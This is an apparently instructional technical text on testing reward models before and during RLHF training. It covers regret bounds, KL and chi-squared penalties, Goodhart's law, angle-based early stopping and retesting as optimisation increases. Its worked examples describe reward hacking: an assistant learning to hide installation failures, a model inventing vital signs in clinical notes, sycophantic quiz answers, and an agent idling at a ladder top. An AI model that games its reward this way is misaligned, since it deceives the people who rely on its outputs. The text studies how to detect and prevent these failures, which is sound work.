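Held-out accuracy is a quick way to compare reward models for best-of-N selection, especially on prompts similar to those they will be used on. It can also reveal serious faults, such as a reward model that regularly scores answers that help with dangerous requests above refusals. But like an error rate on random questions, it can't establish that regret is within a tolerance. A low overall score does not prove that a reward is suboptimal either. One of Shang and colleagues' reward models scored only 30.6 on RewardBench 2, close to chance, but gave two of the four language models their second-largest improvement.

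Better-informed labels would help most with the problem of partial observation. A tester could have people who saw everything relabel some of the held-out comparisons, as in the full-information audit. Twenty such comparisons would usually be enough to tell apart the two reward models in the table above.

The test should also use on-policy samples, meaning answers from the language model being trained. Suppose one in 20 empty logs hides a failure before training. The reward model with the values (2, 2, 0) then agrees with about 95% of the fully informed labels. Training on it teaches the assistant to hide every error, so half of the empty logs hide a failure and the reward model's accuracy drops to about 50%. A single test before training would miss this drop. Shang and colleagues' results also support using the prompts from training, although accuracy on those was still a weak guide.

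Testing with several answers per prompt is closer to how developers use reward models. Suppose a reward model gives one answer in 100 a mistakenly high score that beats every good answer. It makes this mistake on 1% of test items with one rejected answer per prompt, and on about 3% with three. In best-of-16 selection, it picks a bad answer whenever at least one of the 16 has such a score, which happens about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

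## Checking that the verdict survives optimisation

Best-of-16 selection chooses among only 16 answers. Training searches far more widely, so it can lead the policy to make a much rarer mistake every time. Suppose a well-trained installation assistant could achieve a clean install every time, which is worth 5 points. A reward model with access to the full record scores every outcome correctly except one unusual kind of silent failure, which is worth −10 but gets a score of 6.

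If the failure occurs once in 1,000 test cases, the average absolute error is 16/1,000 = 0.016 points, which looks small. A random sample of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. But if the assistant can cause the failure in every installation, the policy that is best under the learned reward will do so, because the learned reward gives 6 points to an installation with the failure and 5 to one without it. The policy's true return is −10, so its regret is 15.

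### When a low average error is enough

A limit on the largest error would have prevented this, because regret is at most twice that error. A test on sampled data instead measures the average error, which can be much smaller than the largest.

For a single choice among outcomes, an average error still gives a guarantee if every outcome is common enough in the test data:

regret ≤ average error / p,

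where p is the frequency of the rarest outcome. Switching from the truly best policy to the one that is best under the learned reward changes each outcome's probability by at most 1, so the regret can't exceed the sum of all the errors. Each error also adds at least p times its size to the average. In the example, the limit is 0.016/0.001 = 16, just above the actual regret of 15. With a tolerance of 1, the average error would have to be at most 0.001.

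Test data are unsafe if a bad outcome is too rare in them. If an outcome is worth L points less than the best one and has a frequency of q, overrating it by slightly more than L makes it look best but adds only about q × L to the average error. In the example, q × L is 0.015, so a test that allows an average error of 0.016 can't rule out a regret of 15. If the outcome never occurs in the test data, q is 0 and even a perfect test result can't rule out this error. A language model can give far more than a million different answers, so p is below one in a million and the guarantee is useless in practice.

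### How far regularisation helps

Developers rarely train a language model all the way to the best policy under the learned reward. They usually penalise it for moving away from the original model, by maximising

average learned reward − KL / β.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new model's answers. The number β measures optimisation pressure, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

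original probability × e^(β × learned reward).

Suppose that before training, 50% of installations are clean, 49.9% end in a visible error worth 0, and 0.1% end in the overrated failure.

| β | Share of overrated failures | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.97 | 4.89 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 5.01 | 4.78 |
| 4 | 9.8% | 5.10 | 3.52 |
| 6 | 45% | 5.45 | −1.70 |
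| 10 | 98% | 5.98 | −9.67 |

Mild training helps because it removes the visible errors. Stronger training replaces clean installs with the overrated failure, so the true reward falls sharply while the learned reward keeps rising. With a tolerance of 1, the policy for β = 2 is acceptable and the policy for β = 4 is not.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound for this kind of training:

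regret ≤ (β / 2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error.

Regret here includes the KL penalty and is measured against the policy that the same training would produce from the true reward. The variance is over the test data. The coverage factor is the highest ratio of any answer's probability after training to its frequency in the test data, whether training uses the learned reward, the true reward or a mixture of the two. In the example, the variance is 0.26. For β = 1, the coverage factor is 5.4, which limits the regret to about 0.7. For β = 4, the coverage factor is 98 and the limit is about 50, which is too high to be useful. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum of the penalised objective.

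Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence from the original model doesn't guarantee a small loss when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a learned reward above t with probability 1/t², and these answers have an average learned reward of 2t. A policy can raise their probability to 10/t, which adds about 20 points to its average learned reward. The KL divergence is about 0.08 for t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000. In the second case, the policy still gives ordinary answers more than 99.99% of the time, so the true reward may not improve at all.

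Weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues found that two reward models appeared to be light-tailed, but they think independence probably fails in practice. Independence fails in the installation example, where the only error is on a very bad outcome.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the χ² divergence instead. They start from a learned reward that correlates with the true one in the situations a base policy encounters. In the installation example, this correlation is 0.98 before training. Optimisation can break the correlation and leave the agent worse off than the base policy, and they define this as reward hacking. For a single choice, the χ² divergence is the sum of (new probability)² / (original probability),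 minus 1. It reacts much more strongly to rare outcomes than the KL divergence does. For the policy that always causes the overrated failure, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the χ² divergence is 999.

For longer tasks, the penalty depends on how much the optimised and base policies differ in how often they reach each state and take each action there. Optimising with this penalty provably gives a lower bound on the improvement over the base policy. In simulated traffic, pandemic control and blood glucose control, and in RLHF, penalising changes in these frequencies led to higher true reward than optimising without a penalty. The guarantee covers only improvement over the base policy, which may itself have high regret.

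### When means look like ends

A learned reward can also lead to a bad policy when no rare outcomes are involved. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a learning algorithm confuses these two motives.

Their example has three states. The agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, here 1%. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a reward of, say, 100, but the agent returns to the common state immediately afterwards. An agent that always tries to move on earns an average reward of 0.97 per step. One that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the lowest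 average possible.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1 point instead of −1, because reaching it is a step towards the goal. Staying there then earns 1 point per step, while moving on earns 0.99. So an error of 2 points in one state leads to the worst policy, even though the goal is worth 100. Potential shaping avoids this because it subtracts the extra points when the agent leaves the state, and it also cancels any gain from staying.

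Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion as a mixture,

learned reward = (1 − b) × true reward + b × value,

where the value of a state is the future reward it leads to under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. They prove that for any fixed b above 0, however small, the learned reward leads to the worst policy in their example if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

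Ordinary reward learning can produce this confusion. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state and consider what each step will lead to, but the algorithm assumes that they judge only the rewards they see. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value up to a constant, so b is 1. In the three-state example, this leads to the worst policy whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01. The learned reward also reproduces people's choice probabilities exactly, so no held-out comparison of this kind can reveal the error. If people instead judge by regret, as in Knox and colleagues' model, the algorithm learns the optimal advantage, which preserves the best policies.

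The theorem about small confusions applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often revisit highly rewarding states but can stay in states that are useful only as a means to an end. They cite earlier experiments with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A tester can look for such behaviour by running the trained agent for much longer than the recordings that people compared.

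### When learning first and optimising afterwards fails

Most methods first learn a reward and then use it to choose an answer. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, construct a case where this order fails but a simple alternative always succeeds. They assume that every answer is either good or bad, and that the learned reward must label each one as such before the learner sees the candidates.

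Their case is equivalent to one in which a restaurant can put between 1 and 101 chillies in a dish. Each guest has a limit from 1 to 100, and a dish is good for that guest if it stays within the limit. For each guest, the kitchen prepares one dish exactly at the limit and another with one more chilli. The limits are random, so earlier guests' limits provide no information about a new guest's.

If a coin toss settles ties, a reward function fixed in advance picks the wrong dish for new guests at least 49.5% of the time. (Hanneke and colleagues give a limit of one half for the labelling error, which is slightly too high.) Yet serving the milder of the two dishes is always right and needs no training data.

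This counterexample doesn't apply to real-valued rewards. A score that falls by 1 point with every chilli would always rank the milder dish higher, even though you couldn't tell from it which dishes are good. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning the reward first can always work with such scores, so their result doesn't show that ordinary RLHF must fail. Their method learns to compare pairs of answers, then runs a tournament among the candidates. It works for some classes of reward functions where learning to label every answer is impossible, provided the true reward belongs to the class and the original model has some minimum chance of giving a good answer.

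They also examine a pessimistic rule that accepts an answer only if it is good under every reward function consistent with the evidence. The rule succeeds in the restaurant example because at least one of the two dishes must be good and the milder one is good whenever the hotter one is, so the milder one must be good. It fails in another example, where either of two answers could be the only good one, so the rule accepts neither. Testers should therefore check the whole procedure, including how it chooses among candidates, because the accuracy of the learned reward doesn't determine how good the chosen answers are.

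### An angle-based rule for stopping

In the installation example, the true reward rose and then fell as training on the learned reward became stronger. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically for environments with finitely many states and actions.

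They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's expected return is found by multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results, so a reward function defines a direction in which returns rise. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

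Training on the learned reward starts inside the solid and moves in that reward's direction. If the angle between the learned and true rewards is below 90 degrees, the true return also rises until the path reaches a face. The path can then only continue along the face, so it turns away from the learned reward's direction and may start to lower the true return. Each further face turns the path more, so stronger optimisation is more dangerous.

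Suppose the tester knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the learned one. If the path has turned by an angle φ, it could be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward's direction, and the true return could fall once this sum exceeds 90 degrees. This gives the stopping rule. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in learned return / distance moved < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the learned reward after removing the parts that no policy can affect.

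For example, suppose θ is 30 degrees, so sin θ is 0.5. On a face where the path runs at 40 degrees to R, each unit of distance gains cos 40° = 0.77 times ‖R‖, and training can continue. If the path runs at 70 degrees to R on the next face, the gain is only 0.34 times ‖R‖, which is below 0.5, so training has to stop. A true reward 30 degrees from R on the side away from the path would be 100 degrees from the path, so continuing would lower its return, but one on the near side would be only 40 degrees from the path, and stopping would give up a gain.

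Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of distance only decreases, the rule stops at the point on the path with the highest worst-case true return. If the gain per unit of distance sometimes increases, the rule may stop at a worse point but still prevents the true return from falling. If the real angle is larger than θ, the result may be as bad as training without the rule.

They tested this on 30,400 combinations of environments, rewards and settings. Without early stopping, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. With the correct angle, the early-stopping rule prevented every fall but usually lost some true reward. The table shows the losses for one of the two training methods, and the other gave similar results.

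| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff with slipping | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with rewarded end states | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

These losses tended to be smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall matters more than achieving high performance.

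Finding θ is the main difficulty. The angle is equivalent to a STARC distance. In the compact version, a distance of d corresponds to an angle of 2 × arcsin(d), so a distance of 0.09 is about 10 degrees. Without a reference reward, the tester would have to use the largest angle between the learned reward and any reward in the tolerance band. If the evaluators saw only the installation log, the band contains rewards more than 90 degrees from the learned reward, and the rule can't approve any training.

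In the comments on a blog post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. He argued that in typical failures the learned reward is not even roughly right outside familiar situations. One co-author accepted that rewards which seem close on typical behaviour can be far apart in angle, because the angle gives all states and actions equal weight. With the overrated failure, for example, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 across the test data but −0.34 when all three outcomes get equal weight, which is an angle of 110 degrees. A tester who estimated θ from typical behaviour would therefore get too small an angle and think the learned reward safer than it is.

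### Retesting as optimisation increases

A tester usually doesn't know the coverage factor or the angle, but can still measure the effect of training. The most direct check is to repeat the full-information audit on the trained policy's outputs. For β = 4, a sample of 100 installations from the trained policy contains about ten overrated failures, while a sample of 100 from before training usually contains none.

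Choosing carefully which outputs to label can expose such errors before the final training. Dandapanthula and colleagues estimate how likely each answer could become under any plausible correction of the reward, and sample answers for labelling in proportion to that estimate. In practice, they train a model on the uncorrected reward and favour its less likely answers. The method assumes that the true and corrected rewards are close to the uncorrected one, which they admit usually can't be verified.

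They tried this with a language model that writes clinical notes. A second model scored the notes for completeness and overrated those that contained invented vital signs. Before the final training, another model revised the scoring instructions using eight labelled notes.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, labelled notes from the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
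| Trained, labelled notes chosen by the new method | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A language model rather than a physician judged the quality, so the absolute figures should be read with some caution. In a second experiment, a model answered quiz questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the reward favoured agreeing with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Training with 256 labels on the model's own answers still raised the error rate above 33%, while training with 256 chosen labels lowered it to 2.1%.

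The tester should also increase optimisation in stages and retest after each one, since the damage can begin early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model for legal reasoning answered 50%, 44% and then 33% of 84 held-out questions correctly after 15, 30 and 45 of 476 training steps, while the reward used in training rose. The KL divergence was only about 0.007 by then, so a limit on KL alone might not have prevented the decline.

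Optimising a flawed reward can lower the true reward from the first step. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed rewards whose largest errors are the same size, using a small model that allows exact calculation. One overrated rare outputs, and optimising it raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. The other most overrated an output that was already common, and the true reward fell from the start. The comparison therefore has to include the untrained policy.

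Before training, it makes sense to write down the stopping rule and the number of outputs to score at each step. For example, the tester could score 200 installations per step and stop when the average true reward is more than two standard errors below the best average so far. In the installation example, this rule would probably miss the small drop between β = 1 and β = 2 but detect the larger one at β = 4. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. If those conditions hold, then after a rise and a real fall in the true reward, further training will only lower it further.

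Random variation can also trigger the rule or make one step look better than it is. With ten independent comparisons that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. After choosing a step, the tester should score a fresh sample from that policy, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. Stopping early reduces optimisation pressure, but as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, this doesn't fix an unreliable reward, so the failures that testing reveals should go back into reward learning.

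A successful retest supports using the reward only in the tested environment and up to the tested optimisation pressure. With β = 2, the installation assistant has a regret of about 0.2. Suppose a company trains it with the same β for older computers, where the untrained assistant causes the overrated failure in 2% of installations instead of 0.1%. The trained assistant then causes this failure in 23% of installations and has a regret of 3.4. A larger β, more candidates in best-of-N selection or a different original model can also increase regret, so each requires a new test.
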